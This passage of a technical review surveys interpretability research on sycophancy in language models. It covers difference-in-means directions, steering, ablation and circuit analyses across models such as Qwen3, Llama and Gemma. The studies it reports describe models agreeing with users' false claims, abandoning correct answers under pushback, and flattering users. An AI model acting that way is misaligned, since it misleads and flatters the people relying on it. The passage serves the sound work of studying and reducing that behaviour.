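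The difference is also expected for a simpler reason: only the familiar tasks were used to define the task subspace, so their hidden states should lie largely within it. A useful control would be a familiar task that is not among the 12, such as naming a country's currency. If its R² were also close to that of ordinary prose, the low values for the variants would show only that their task vectors were missing from the subspace, not that the model treats unfamiliar tasks differently.

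## Do distinct behaviours of language models lie along orthogonal directions?

Unlike Yan and colleagues, researchers who study chatbot behaviour often intervene on pretrained language models, editing the hidden state to strengthen or suppress a behaviour. The best-studied case for our purposes is sycophancy, meaning flattery or excessive agreement with the user. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) argue that it consists of several behaviours with separate directions.

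### Agreement and praise

Suppose a user believes that 18 − 12 = 5 and asks what the model thinks. If the model answers 5, it repeats a false claim, which Vennemeyer and colleagues call sycophantic agreement. If the user had said 6 and the model answered 6, that would be genuine agreement. An answer that also calls the user brilliant counts as sycophantic praise, whether or not the user's claim is correct.

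A model might also answer 5 because it cannot subtract. To exclude such cases, Vennemeyer and colleagues kept only questions that the model reliably answers correctly when the user gives no opinion. They then varied the user's claim, the model's answer and the praise independently across nine datasets, one of arithmetic problems and eight of simple facts, such as which country a city is in. The user in these conversations is a mathematics professor, so praise for solving 18 − 12 is clearly excessive.

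For each behaviour, they computed a difference-in-means direction, which is the mean end-of-response hidden state of responses that show the behaviour minus the mean for those that don't. A response's score is the dot product of its hidden state with this direction. The AUROC, which measures how well the score detects the behaviour, is the probability that a random response with the behaviour scores higher than a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

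In Qwen3-30B, a language model from Alibaba, the directions for the two kinds of agreement had an AUROC of about 0.6 to 0.8 in layers 5 to 15 and above 0.97 in layers 20 to 30. The early layers mainly distinguished agreement from disagreement. Praise was easy to detect from layer 8 onwards. High scores at the end of a response are unsurprising, since by then it is clear from the text whether the model agreed and whether it praised the user.

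### The angles between them

Each behaviour has nine directions per layer, one from each dataset. For each behaviour, Vennemeyer and colleagues scaled these to unit length, stacked them into a matrix and used singular value decomposition to find the one direction that best fits all nine. They then measured the cosines between the resulting directions for different behaviours.

In layers 2 to 10 of Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement had a cosine of about 0.99. The cosine fell after layer 10, reaching about 0.07 by layer 25, and rose moderately from layer 30 onwards. The cosine between praise and either kind of agreement stayed below 0.2 in every layer.

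These values are small, but larger than chance would produce if hidden states varied equally in all directions. With 2,048 dimensions, a common width for models of this kind, two random directions have a typical cosine of 0.022. A cosine of 0.07 is three times as large, and 0.2 is nine times as large. But real hidden states vary more in some directions than in others, which raises the chance value by an unknown amount. Vennemeyer and colleagues compared their detection scores with those for random labels, but they give no such baseline for the angles. A baseline could come from assigning the behaviour labels at random, computing new difference-in-means directions and measuring their cosines.

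As in the experiments on small transformers, the fall in similarity is better evidence than the low value it reaches. Vennemeyer and colleagues found the same pattern in four other models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The two kinds of agreement share a direction in the early layers and split in the middle layers, while praise is nearly orthogonal to both throughout.

#### Two directions can share a feature and still be orthogonal

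It is tempting to conclude that sycophantic and genuine agreement have nothing in common by layer 25, but the geometry doesn't require this. Suppose the hidden state encodes two things along orthogonal directions: whether the model agrees with the user, and whether its answer is true. Let a and r be +1 for yes and −1 for no, so that

h = a·p + r·q

The four kinds of response then form the corners of a rectangle, with genuine agreement at p + q and sycophantic agreement at p − q. The other two corners are disagreements, one with a true answer and one with a false answer.

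If all four are equally common, the difference-in-means direction for either kind of agreement runs along a diagonal of the rectangle. The cosine between the diagonals is

(‖p‖² − ‖q‖²) / (‖p‖² + ‖q‖²)

which is zero when the rectangle is a square. The two directions are then orthogonal, even though both contain the same agreement vector p. A cosine of 0.99 would mean that p is about 14 times as long as q, and a cosine of 0.07 that they are almost equally long. The measured angles would therefore fit a model that represents agreement in the same way throughout and gradually adds information about truth. They show that the middle layers distinguish the two kinds of agreement, but not that each kind has its own agreement feature.

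This explanation does not apply to praise in the same way, because praise varied independently of agreement and truth in the data. Its difference-in-means direction should therefore not contain either of them.

### Steering one behaviour at a time

To test whether models use these directions, Vennemeyer and colleagues steered three models by adding a multiple of a direction to the hidden state. They repeated this at every layer and recorded how often each behaviour occurred. The table shows the average changes in percentage points. A layer counts as selective if the target behaviour changed by at least 3 points and by at least three times as much as either other behaviour, treating changes below 1 point as 1.

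| Model | Direction | Change in the target behaviour | Largest change in another behaviour | Selective layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 | 54% |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 | 31% |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 | 35% |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 | 25% |
| Qwen3-4B | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 | 17% |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 | 11% |
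| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 | 63% |

Steering always changed the target behaviour much more than the others. For the two kinds of agreement, however, the design of the experiment could produce this result even if the model had a single direction for agreement in general. Before steering, the model agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones, because it knew all the answers. Vennemeyer and colleagues therefore steered towards sycophantic agreement and away from genuine agreement. Adding a general agreement direction would increase agreement with false claims, but agreement with true claims was already at its maximum and could not rise. Subtracting it would reduce agreement with true claims, but agreement with false ones was already near zero and could hardly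 fall.

The results for praise don't have this problem. Adding the praise direction did little to make the two Qwen models accept more false claims. It should have made them accept more if it also encouraged agreement.

#### Harder questions

TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, provides a better test of the two kinds of agreement. Without steering, Qwen3-30B agreed with a false claim in 49.8% of its answers and with a true one in 6.2%, so steering could raise or lower either rate. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

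| Intervention | Agreement with false claims | Agreement with true claims |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the sycophantic direction | −4.5 | −0.2 |
| Add the sycophantic direction | +2.9 | +0.1 |
| Subtract the genuine direction | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| Add the genuine direction | +0.9 | +2.9 |

Vennemeyer and colleagues summarise these results as selectivity scores of 4.5 for the sycophantic direction and 2.9 for the genuine one. The changes are small, even though the steering was eight times as strong as in the main experiment. But they are hard to explain with a single agreement direction, because adding the genuine direction increased agreement with true claims by almost half and agreement with false claims by only 2% of its original rate. The rectangle could still explain this, since moving along one diagonal doesn't change the position along the other.

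The evidence from longer conversations is mixed. On SYCON-Bench, where a user presses a false belief over several turns, adding the sycophantic direction made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 for the genuine direction. The effects on how often the model reversed its position were closer, with 0.14 more reversals per conversation for the sycophantic direction and 0.10 more for the genuine one.

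#### Removing the other directions

Vennemeyer and colleagues also removed one behaviour's directions from the hidden states and tested whether they could still detect the others. In the later layers, removing a behaviour's own directions reduced the AUROC for detecting it to about 0.5, while the other two remained detectable. In the early layers, removing the directions for one kind of agreement made the other kind harder to detect. All five models showed this pattern.

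This test mostly repeats the angle measurement. If P is the matrix that removes a subspace and w is the detection direction, then (Ph)·w = h·(Pw). When w is already nearly orthogonal to the subspace, Pw is almost equal to w, so the score hardly changes. Removing one diagonal in the rectangle likewise leaves the other intact.

They then repeated the steering in Qwen3-30B after removing the directions of the other two behaviours, and steering remained selective. It therefore does not depend on the small overlaps between directions. A more demanding test would remove the difference between all agreement and all disagreement, side p of the rectangle. If both kinds of agreement depend on this difference, steering should become less effective for both.

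### The same behaviours in other models and experiments

Some models represent different kinds of sycophancy more separately than others. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared factual sycophancy, where the model gives up a correct statement under pressure, with opinion sycophancy, where it abandons a neutral position to endorse the user's view. The difference-in-means directions for the two had a cosine of 0.84 in Gemma-3-12B but −0.11 in Llama-3.1-8B.

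They also trained a linear classifier on each kind of sycophancy and tested it on the other. In Gemma, the classifier trained on factual sycophancy had an AUROC of 0.98 on new factual examples and 0.91 on opinions. In Llama, the values were 0.91 and 0.61. So two behaviours that share a direction in one model can be nearly orthogonal in another.

The behaviours also weren't fully independent, even though their directions were nearly orthogonal. When Baez and colleagues steered Llama with the direction for opinion sycophancy, the rate of opinion sycophancy varied by 59 percentage points. Steering with the factual direction still changed that rate by 19 points. The rate of factual sycophancy varied by 22 points with its own direction and 11 with the opinion direction, although the smaller effect was less regular. The cosine between the two directions was −0.11, so if the effect depended only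 on the component along the target direction, steering with the other direction would have had a much smaller effect, with the opposite sign. Later layers must be combining the two signals, or each direction must contain something else that affects both behaviours.

Separating the directions was still useful. Baez and colleagues could reduce opinion sycophancy in Llama to 7% by adjusting two directions independently, but only to 14% by adjusting one combined direction, before too many answers became unclassifiable. For factual sycophancy, the figures were closer, at 9% and 11%. Some improvement is expected, because two adjustable strengths allow more combinations than one.

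#### One direction for both kinds of agreement

Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, found that sycophantic and factual agreement lay in separate subspaces but could not be controlled separately. He asked Llama-3-8B about both sides of a topic, such as whether cats are better than dogs and whether dogs are better than cats. If the model agreed with both, he counted the agreement as sycophantic. For factual agreement, he used true statements, such as that the Earth is round.

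He applied PCA to the hidden states for each kind of agreement and compared the resulting subspaces. Their similarity was 0.153 on a scale from 0 (orthogonal) to 1 (identical), compared with 0.317 when he split the same hidden states at random. However, the two groups also differ in topic. A random split puts examples of the same topic in both halves, which would increase the similarity even if sycophancy had no representation of its own. Randomly assigning whole topics to each half would be a fairer comparison.

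Buchan steered the model along the difference between all disagreement and all agreement. This direction had almost equal components in the two subspaces, but sycophantic agreement fell by 89% from a starting rate of 93%, while factual agreement fell by only 14% from 96%. The size of the component in each subspace therefore did not predict how much the behaviour would change. Buchan suggests that the difference in effect arises later, as the model generates its answer, or in individual attention heads whose outputs are hard to distinguish in the residual stream.

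These results show that a direction computed from mixed examples can suppress true and false agreement together, even when the hidden states distinguish them. This doesn't contradict the results of Vennemeyer and colleagues, who used a separate direction for each kind of agreement.

### A direction that did not survive validation

In September 2026, Aamir and Bin Adil reported in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* that a direction can look convincing even when it arises by chance from the sample. They studied Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B on trivia questions. After each answer, the user pushed back in one of four ways, such as asking whether the model was sure or claiming to be an expert. The models changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 42% and 43% of cases.

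The researchers looked for a direction in the hidden state just before the second answer that would predict whether the model would keep its first answer or give in. For each question with both outcomes, they subtracted the mean hidden state when the model kept its answer from the mean when it gave in, then averaged these differences over questions. Comparing answers to the same question keeps the topic from affecting the direction.

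In a pilot with 52 conversations about 13 questions, the direction had an AUROC of 0.81, but this could be due to chance. The hidden states had 1,536 dimensions, and with so few examples in so many dimensions, two groups will differ along many directions by accident. The difference in means adds up these accidental differences, so a direction can separate its own training examples even if the labels are meaningless.

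Aamir and Bin Adil used three checks to detect this:

- They left out all conversations about one question, computed the direction from the rest and tested it on the question left out. Leaving out single conversations would not be enough, because conversations about the same question are nearly identical.
- They shuffled the labels within each question 20 times and repeated the procedure, to find out what AUROC it gives when there is nothing to detect.
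- They applied the same procedure to a difference that certainly exists, between prompts with and without pushback.

Before running the test, they decided to count a direction as usable only if its AUROC was at least 0.70 and more than two standard deviations above the average for shuffled labels.

The pilot's AUROC fell to 0.53 on questions it had not used. With all the data, the best layer reached 0.582 in Qwen and 0.548 in Llama. Shuffled labels set limits of 0.574 and 0.581, so Qwen showed a very weak signal and Llama showed none. The direction for the presence of pushback had an AUROC of 1.000 in both models, so the procedure can find a strong direction.

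This result doesn't refute the findings in larger models. Vennemeyer and colleagues used thousands of examples and tested their directions on new ones, so overfitting on this scale is unlikely to explain their scores. They also measured the hidden state after the response instead of before it, and recognising sycophancy in a finished response is much easier than predicting it. Their scores depended heavily on the position. In layer 30 of Llama-3.3-70B, their AUROC for arithmetic was 0.97 at the end of the response but 0.68 two tokens earlier, and for a set of factual claims it dropped from 1.00 to 0.56.

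Aamir and Bin Adil planned to test the effect of removing the direction only if it passed their threshold. It did not, so they did not run that experiment. A direction that fails to detect a behaviour could still steer it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) found in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that, for truthfulness and sentiment in three language models, the direction that best detects a concept is not the one that best steers it. The best steering directions were consistently closer to the difference in means. The measured angles can therefore depend on which kind of direction is compared, as with the beliefs in Ehrlich and colleagues' transformers.

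### Searching for subspaces without labels

All these studies begin with a list of behaviours and look for their directions. Huang and Hahn's method, neighbour distance minimisation, instead divides the whole hidden state into subspaces without a predefined list of what to find.

The method builds on their idea that mutually exclusive features can share a subspace. In the room with three coordinates, suppose three arrows on the floor represent the three possible values of one variable, and two arrows on the vertical axis represent the two values of another. Each hidden state is the sum of one arrow from each group, and the arrows' lengths vary. If we project many hidden states onto the floor, they lie on three lines, so most points have a close neighbour. If we project them onto a wall instead, the two variables mix and the points spread over the surface, with larger gaps between them.

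Huang and Hahn search for a division into subspaces that makes the distances between nearest neighbours small within each subspace. They rotate a large collection of hidden states and split the new coordinates into blocks, each of which is a candidate subspace. Within each block, they find every point's nearest neighbour, then adjust the rotation to reduce the average distance. They periodically estimate the mutual information between blocks, which measures how much information one block provides about another. They merge pairs that share too much and continue until no such pairs remain.

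Like Yan and colleagues' restricted search, the method guarantees that the subspaces are orthogonal, here because a rotation keeps the coordinate axes at right angles. Huang and Hahn acknowledge this assumption and suggest that it may be one reason why some of the smaller subspaces have no clear interpretation. The subspaces are evidence that the model itself keeps information in orthogonal directions only if they correspond to separate pieces of information better than other orthogonal subspaces do.

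#### Testing the blocks

Huang and Hahn tested this in GPT-2 Small, an early language model in which other researchers had already traced how certain information moves between layers. In one test, the model reads "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 32. They replaced the 13 blocks of the hidden state, one at a time, with their values from the same sentence with 1701 instead of 1732. Replacing one block, which had 64 of the 768 dimensions, reduced the probability of a valid year by 30 percentage points. Replacing any other block reduced it by no more than about 5 points.

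Huang and Hahn used the Gini coefficient to measure how concentrated the effect was in five such tests. The coefficient is 0 when all blocks have the same effect and approaches 1 when a single block has all of it. The average was 0.71, compared with 0.21 for random orthogonal blocks of the same sizes and 0.38 for the better of two divisions based on PCA. They chose their method's settings using these same tests, so 0.71 is somewhat optimistic, but all 24 settings they tried scored at least 0.52, far above the random blocks.

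Many blocks also had a recognisable meaning. In the fifth layer, separate blocks encoded the current token, the preceding token, the position in the text and the general topic.

Their experiment on larger models comes closest to a double dissociation. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a text stating that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, then asked it to complete a sentence about his prize. The model could copy "Literature" from the text or recall "Physics" from its training. Without intervention, it followed the text about 60% of the time.

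They then replaced a block of 256 dimensions with its value from a prompt about an invented person, for whom the model had no knowledge to recall. After this change, the model always followed the text. They also replaced the same block with its value from a prompt that changed only the first mention of Planck, which makes copying harder, but this had no effect. A block of 64 dimensions affected copying but not recall. With random or PCA-based blocks, the effects on copying and recall usually increased or decreased together.

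These interventions show that the two sources of knowledge can depend on different parts of the hidden state, but not that the blocks contain the knowledge itself. Huang and Hahn point out that a block might instead contain the person's name or the fact that the name occurs twice, either of which could help the model retrieve an answer. Other blocks affected both sources.

### Meaning and spelling

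Another way to find subspaces is to use the model's weights. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, used two groups of attention heads in Llama-2-7b, one that copies the meanings of earlier words and one that copies the exact tokens. For each group, they added up the matrices that determine what its 80 strongest heads read and write. Multiplying a hidden state by the resulting matrix should keep the information that these heads copy and reduce the rest.

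They tested this with word analogies. Starting from the hidden state for "Athens", subtracting "Greece" and adding "China" should give a vector close to "Beijing". With the original hidden states, the nearest word was correct 47% of the time. Multiplying the hidden states by the matrix for meaning raised accuracy to 80%. The matrix for tokens worked better when the analogy involved spelling, as in "coding" minus "code" plus "dance", which should give "dancing".

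The two kinds of information are not completely separate. Analogies between singular and plural nouns worked with either matrix, perhaps because a plural noun differs from its singular in both meaning and spelling. For verbs, whose plural form mostly reflects agreement with the subject, only the token matrix worked.

Neither matrix selects a subspace, because each has full rank and keeps all 4,096 dimensions to some extent. But Feucht and colleagues found that 256 dimensions were enough for the same accuracy. They did not measure the angles between the two sets of dimensions. Any measured overlap would have to be compared with the overlap expected between two random subspaces of that size, which is 256/4096, or about 6%. The improvement in accuracy does not imply orthogonality either, because a matrix can remove information about spelling even if that information overlaps with information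 about meaning.

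## Does a separate representation imply a separate computation?

Most of the angles in the previous sections describe hidden states at a single layer. How the model uses those states depends on its later layers, which can mix directions that were orthogonal earlier.

### How a layer can mix orthogonal directions

Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, with signal A along (1, 0) and signal B along (0, 1), and the next layer adds a copy of the second coordinate to the first. With the residual connection included, the layer multiplies the hidden state by the matrix [[1, 1], [0, 1]]. This leaves (1, 0) unchanged but turns (0, 1) into (1, 1), so the two signals, which were orthogonal before the layer, are now 45 degrees apart (a cosine of about 0.71). A readout along (1, −1) can still recover A alone, but a readout along (1, 0), which returned A before the layer, now returns A + B.

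Normalisation makes the component along one direction depend on the components orthogonal to it, even if no weight matrix mixes them. Let u and v be orthogonal vectors of length 1. The hidden state 3u + 4v has length 5, so rescaling it to length 1 gives 0.60u + 0.80v. If the coefficient of v rises from 4 to 12, the normalised coefficient of u falls to 0.24, although its coefficient before normalisation is still 3. A neuron that activates when the normalised coefficient of u exceeds 0.5 would respond to the original state but not to the new one.

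Normalisation also affects ablation experiments. Removing v from 3u + 4v raises the normalised u-part from 0.60 to 1, so removing a direction orthogonal to u could change an ability that relies on u. The effect is tiny if v is a small part of the hidden state. If the hidden state also has a component of length 50 orthogonal to both u and v, removing v raises the normalised u-part by only 0.3%.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found that orthogonal directions for a single behaviour can influence each other under intervention, and they proposed a stricter criterion called representational independence. Two directions meet it if intervening on either one does not affect the other, even through linear or nonlinear effects in later layers. A and B in the matrix example above fail this test because removing B changes the first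 coordinate of the output, although removing A leaves the second unchanged. The angle between two directions is symmetric, so it cannot show this one-way influence.

### Independent updates in shared attention heads

The same parts of a model may carry out two computations that don't influence each other. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, examined this in transformers trained on factored processes, like those of Shai and colleagues. The model has to update its belief about each process independently, and it holds these beliefs in orthogonal subspaces. But its attention heads don't necessarily divide up by process. A head may handle one process by itself, combine with other heads to update the belief about one process, or contribute to updates for several. Which of these happens depends on the spectrum of the generating process, the number of heads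 and the course of training.

The reason is that training constrains only the sum of what the heads write. Each head has an attention pattern, which sets how much weight it gives to each earlier position, and a pair of matrices that determine what it copies from there and into which directions. For example, suppose that the correct update for process X gives weight 0.8 to the latest token and 0.2 to the one before, while process Y needs weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Two heads could achieve this as follows:

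| | Attention to latest token | Attention to previous token | Strength of copying for X | Strength of copying for Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Head 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

For X, the total weight on the latest token is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8, as required. The other three totals are also correct, although neither head's attention pattern is the right one for either process. Two heads, each handling one process, would produce the same output.

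The workshop study therefore introduces effective subspace attention, a number that combines the attention patterns with what the heads copy into a given subspace. In the example, the corresponding values for X are 0.8 and 0.2, regardless of which heads produce them. Researchers can use this measure to recognise a precise computation even when the individual attention patterns look meaningless.

The two updates can share heads without depending on each other. If the attention weights depend only on position, changing the symbols of Y does not change what reaches the subspace for X. But removing head 1 would damage both updates, so ablating heads would show no dissociation between the two computations, even though they are independent. The updates would interact if the attention weights depended on content. For example, a symbol of Y that drew head 1's attention away from the latest token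 would also disturb the update for X.

A single head can have many such roles. According to *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024), a head may be able to attend to more subspaces than it has dimensions, by encoding each subspace as a combination of a few of the head's directions.

### Three modes of sycophancy

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, compared representations and attention heads in Gemma-2-9B-it, a chat model from Google. They distinguish three modes of sycophancy: accommodation (agreeing out of warmth), flattery (seeking approval) and conflict avoidance. They gave the model 948 situations involving social pressure, each with a neutral system prompt and with three prompts describing personas, one for each mode. Subtracting the hidden state for the neutral prompt removed what the situation contributed.

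Linear classifiers identified the mode perfectly from layer 14, the earliest layer examined. A classifier given only the response text was right 57.8% of the time. The perfect score is unsurprising because each persona has its own instructions in the prompt. Without persona prompts, when only the situation suggested a mode, accuracy at layer 18 was still 96.7%. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the classifiers may be detecting patterns in how the situations were worded.

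Representations can be perfectly separated without being orthogonal. The horizontal axis separates the points (10, 1) and (10, −1), but the cosine between them is 0.98. The subspaces of the three modes likewise have nearly parallel leading directions, and almost none of their dimensions are orthogonal to each other. The study therefore tests whether distinguishable representations have distinct computations, not whether orthogonal ones do.

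Jain and colleagues identified the eight directions along which a mode's hidden states varied most. They added the mode's average shift along these directions to the hidden state for a neutral prompt and measured how much of the mode's effect on behaviour this reproduced. In a second experiment, they removed a mode's directions from the last token's hidden state and measured the change in next-token probabilities, on a scale where 0% is the effect of removing random directions and 100% is the effect of setting the whole layer to zero. They also removed individual attention heads.

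| Mode | Effect reproduced by adding its directions | Effect of removing its directions at layer 22 | Heads selective for the mode, out of 96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodation | 86% | 6.3% | 26 |
| Flattery | 98% | 0.8% | 0 |
| Conflict avoidance | 40% | 1.2% | 0 |

The detailed results show that the modes largely share the same attention heads, although the abstract describes them as relying on "distinct attention circuitry". Only accommodation had heads whose removal disrupted it more than the other modes, and removing all of its highest-priority heads together had less than 5% of the effect of disabling the layer. Flattery had the most compact representation but no dedicated head.

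However, removing one head at a time can miss dedicated groups of heads. Removing two heads in layer 22 together affected accommodation much more than removing them separately. Other pairs compensated for each other, so removing both did little additional damage.

The modes were furthest apart at layer 18, but removing their directions there had little effect. Removing them had the most effect at layer 22 for accommodation and layer 26 for conflict avoidance. A classifier can therefore recover information from a layer where changing that information hardly affects the output.

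### Sufficient but not necessary

In Jain and colleagues' experiment, adding a mode's directions was often sufficient to produce most of its effect, but the directions were not necessary, because the effect largely survived their removal. Redundancy can explain this combination. Suppose that two orthogonal directions carry copies of the same signal, with strengths s₁ and s₂, and that a later layer responds with strength

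min(1, s₁ + s₂)

For a neutral prompt, both strengths are 0, and raising s₁ to 1 produces the full response. When the model shows the behaviour without intervention, both strengths are 1, and lowering s₁ to 0 does not change the response.

A double dissociation is tested by removing each subspace, so two subspaces with separate functions can fail to show one if each has a backup elsewhere. Selective steering, such as Vennemeyer and colleagues' steering of agreement and praise, shows that a direction can control a behaviour, but not that the model normally relies on that direction.

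The low values for removal may also reflect how Jain and colleagues tested it. They changed only the last token at one layer, so later layers could retrieve the same information from earlier tokens, including the persona's instructions. Setting a whole layer to zero also destroys much unrelated information, so any smaller intervention looks weak by comparison.

The high values for addition are also ambiguous because the modes share a leading direction, so adding one mode's directions may partly produce sycophancy in general. Jain and colleagues say they have not yet shown that these directions can move a prompt from one mode to another.

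#### Steering compared with natural behaviour

In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) directly tested whether steering uses the same computation as natural behaviour. They searched the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for circuits, which are sets of connections between the model's components that account for a behaviour.

Steering against a sycophancy direction lowered the model's average sycophancy score from 80.2 to 38.7. A circuit of 2,998 connections, about 4% of the candidates, transmitted nearly all of this effect. The score was 39.4 when steering could act only through these connections and 80.0 when it could act only through the others.

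Natural sycophancy, which the researchers induced with an instruction, needed a much broader circuit. With 9,776 connections intact, the score fell from its normal 82 to 27. It took about 100,000 connections to keep the score at 75, compared with a normal 81. These counts are not directly comparable with the one for steering, because the steering circuit begins at layer 20 and the natural one at the input. But the compact steering circuit was not enough to explain how the model produces sycophancy without steering.

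They also ran each question twice, once with an instruction to be sycophantic and once with an instruction not to be, and swapped parts of the hidden state at layer 20 between the two runs. They measured how much the swap reduced the instruction's effect on the model's preference for a sycophantic answer over a normal one.

| Part of the hidden state replaced | Share of the instruction's effect removed |
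|---|---|
| Component along the sycophancy direction | 29.7% |
| Everything orthogonal to that direction | 48.5% |
| Complete hidden state | 80.8% |

A single direction accounted for 30% of the effect, which is substantial in a space with thousands of dimensions, but the rest of the hidden state had a larger effect. The experiment used stored answers, so it does not show how much the model's freely written responses would change. For refusal, one direction accounted for almost all of the tested effect. The difference between steering and natural computation therefore varies by behaviour.

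### The same heads writing in orthogonal directions

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) gives a clearer example of orthogonal directions with shared computation. The study covers twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Pandey measured how much each attention head's average output differed between prompts where the user held a correct opinion and prompts where the user held a wrong one. Pandey then made the same comparison between true and false statements, with no user involved.

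The heads with the largest differences were often the same. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, 13 of the top 15 were on both lists, compared with about one expected by chance. Across the twelve models, the lists shared 40% to 87% of their heads. Some of this overlap is general, because lists for unrelated tasks about sentiment and topic also overlapped four to seven times as much as expected by chance. But lists for tasks that involved judging correctness overlapped 12 to 25 times as much as expected by chance.

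Pandey then looked at agreement with opinions on contested questions, which have no factual answer. In five models, this agreement involved many of the same heads, but they wrote along a direction nearly orthogonal to the one for factual correctness. The cosine was always between −0.14 and 0.14, which still allows more overlap than chance. Even so, the result shows that the same heads can be used for two tasks without writing the same information for both, because a head's output depends on what it reads and can vary along many directions.

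Removing the shared heads from Gemma-2-2B raised its rate of sycophancy from 28% to 81%, but factual accuracy barely changed, going from 69% to 70%. The heads were among the strongest writers for both tasks, yet only the model's resistance to a user's false belief depended on them. A large difference in a head's output is therefore not evidence that a task depends on that head. Pandey reports similar results for factual accuracy in other models, but in Qwen3-8B it was 50% both before and after the heads were removed. If half of the statements were true, that is no better than guessing, so accuracy had little room to fall.

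The same kind of test no longer established necessity in models with 70 billion parameters. Pandey attributes this to redundancy, since other interventions still affected sycophancy in these models. For example, removing the sycophancy direction from the residual stream of Llama-3.3-70B raised sycophancy by 27 percentage points.

### One computation across several heads

If heads can share several computations, a head may be the wrong unit to study. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) instead divided the weights of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into simple components. Each component reads along one direction and writes along another, and the components add up to the original weights. The method searches for components of which only a few matter for any given input. The others must be removable in any combination, including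 those chosen to do the most damage.

The resulting components in the attention layers usually spanned several heads. Many language models have a "previous-token head", which mostly attends to the token just before the current one. The small model had one too, but part of that head's behaviour came from a pair of components that also acted in other heads. Removing one of the pair greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing other components of the same kind had no distinguishable effect on average attention. This is causal evidence that one computation was distributed over several heads.

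However, these heads carried different information. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the subspaces the heads read from, giving more weight to directions along which the data varied more. These overlapped about as much as random subspaces or slightly less. The subspaces the heads wrote to overlapped about as much as random ones or slightly more. Bushnaq and colleagues call this evidence weak. If it is right, the heads share the computation that decides where to attend, but transfer information from largely distinct subspaces.

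One component, which helped detect phrases such as "it is" and "there is", was less widely spread, with most of its weight in two heads. The detailed analysis covers only one layer of a small model, so it does not show how common either arrangement is in larger models.

### Circuits dedicated to particular tasks

Other researchers have found small sets of heads that mainly serve one kind of task. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared twelve tasks in GPT-2 Small. They divided the model into 168 units (144 attention heads and 24 parts of MLP sublayers) and identified the units that mattered for every task and those that mattered for one family of tasks.

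They then restricted the residual stream to the subspace associated with a set of units and measured the change in how strongly the model preferred the right answer to a wrong one. The table shows this change for some of the tasks, giving a range for families that contain several tasks. In the indirect-object task, the model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary".

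| Set of units | Comparing numbers | Subject-verb agreement | Facts about countries | Indirect object | Gender bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 universal units | 0.86 to 0.99 | 1.74 to 1.79 | 1.25 to 1.47 | 0.86 | 4.51 |
| 2 for comparing numbers | 0.32 to 0.40 | −0.06 to −0.02 | −0.13 to −0.05 | −0.50 | −0.06 |
| 2 for agreement | 0.00 to 0.01 | 0.53 to 0.80 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 2.20 |
| 1 for countries | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.59 to 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
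| 6 for indirect objects | −0.21 to −0.12 | −0.08 to −0.04 | −0.16 to −0.12 | 0.67 | −0.46 |

All nine universal units are attention heads in the first three layers, and they helped with every task. The specialised heads are in the last five layers. GPT-2 Small therefore appears to process its input with shared heads before the specialised heads complete the task.

The unit for countries is the best example of a dedicated component, since it had almost no effect on other tasks. Other sets are less cleanly separated. The two units for agreement affected gender bias more than agreement itself. Zhang and colleagues call the effects of the two number heads on other tasks negligible, but their table shows a statistically significant drop of 0.50 on the indirect-object task. The test also measures whether a subspace is enough to support a task, not whether the task fails without it.

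Copying is another example. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and help the model repeat what followed it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found circuits for copying words of different frequencies in Pythia, a family of open language models. All these circuits shared every induction head in Pythia-1b and seven of the eight in Pythia-410m. The copying mechanism is therefore stable, using the same heads for common and rare words, but this result doesn't show whether those heads also do other things.

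Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether circuits are specific to their tasks, using five models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. They removed each task's circuit and compared the loss of accuracy on that task with the average loss from removing the other tasks' circuits. They tested circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP sublayers, and circuits made of individual MLP neurons, using two methods to find them.

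| Unit of the circuit | Extra accuracy lost when removing a task's own circuit | Typical share of one example's circuit that recurs in at least half of the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP sublayers | 0.7 to 5.4 percentage points | 78% to 89% |
| Individual neurons | 26.8 to 29.4 percentage points | 4% to 5% |

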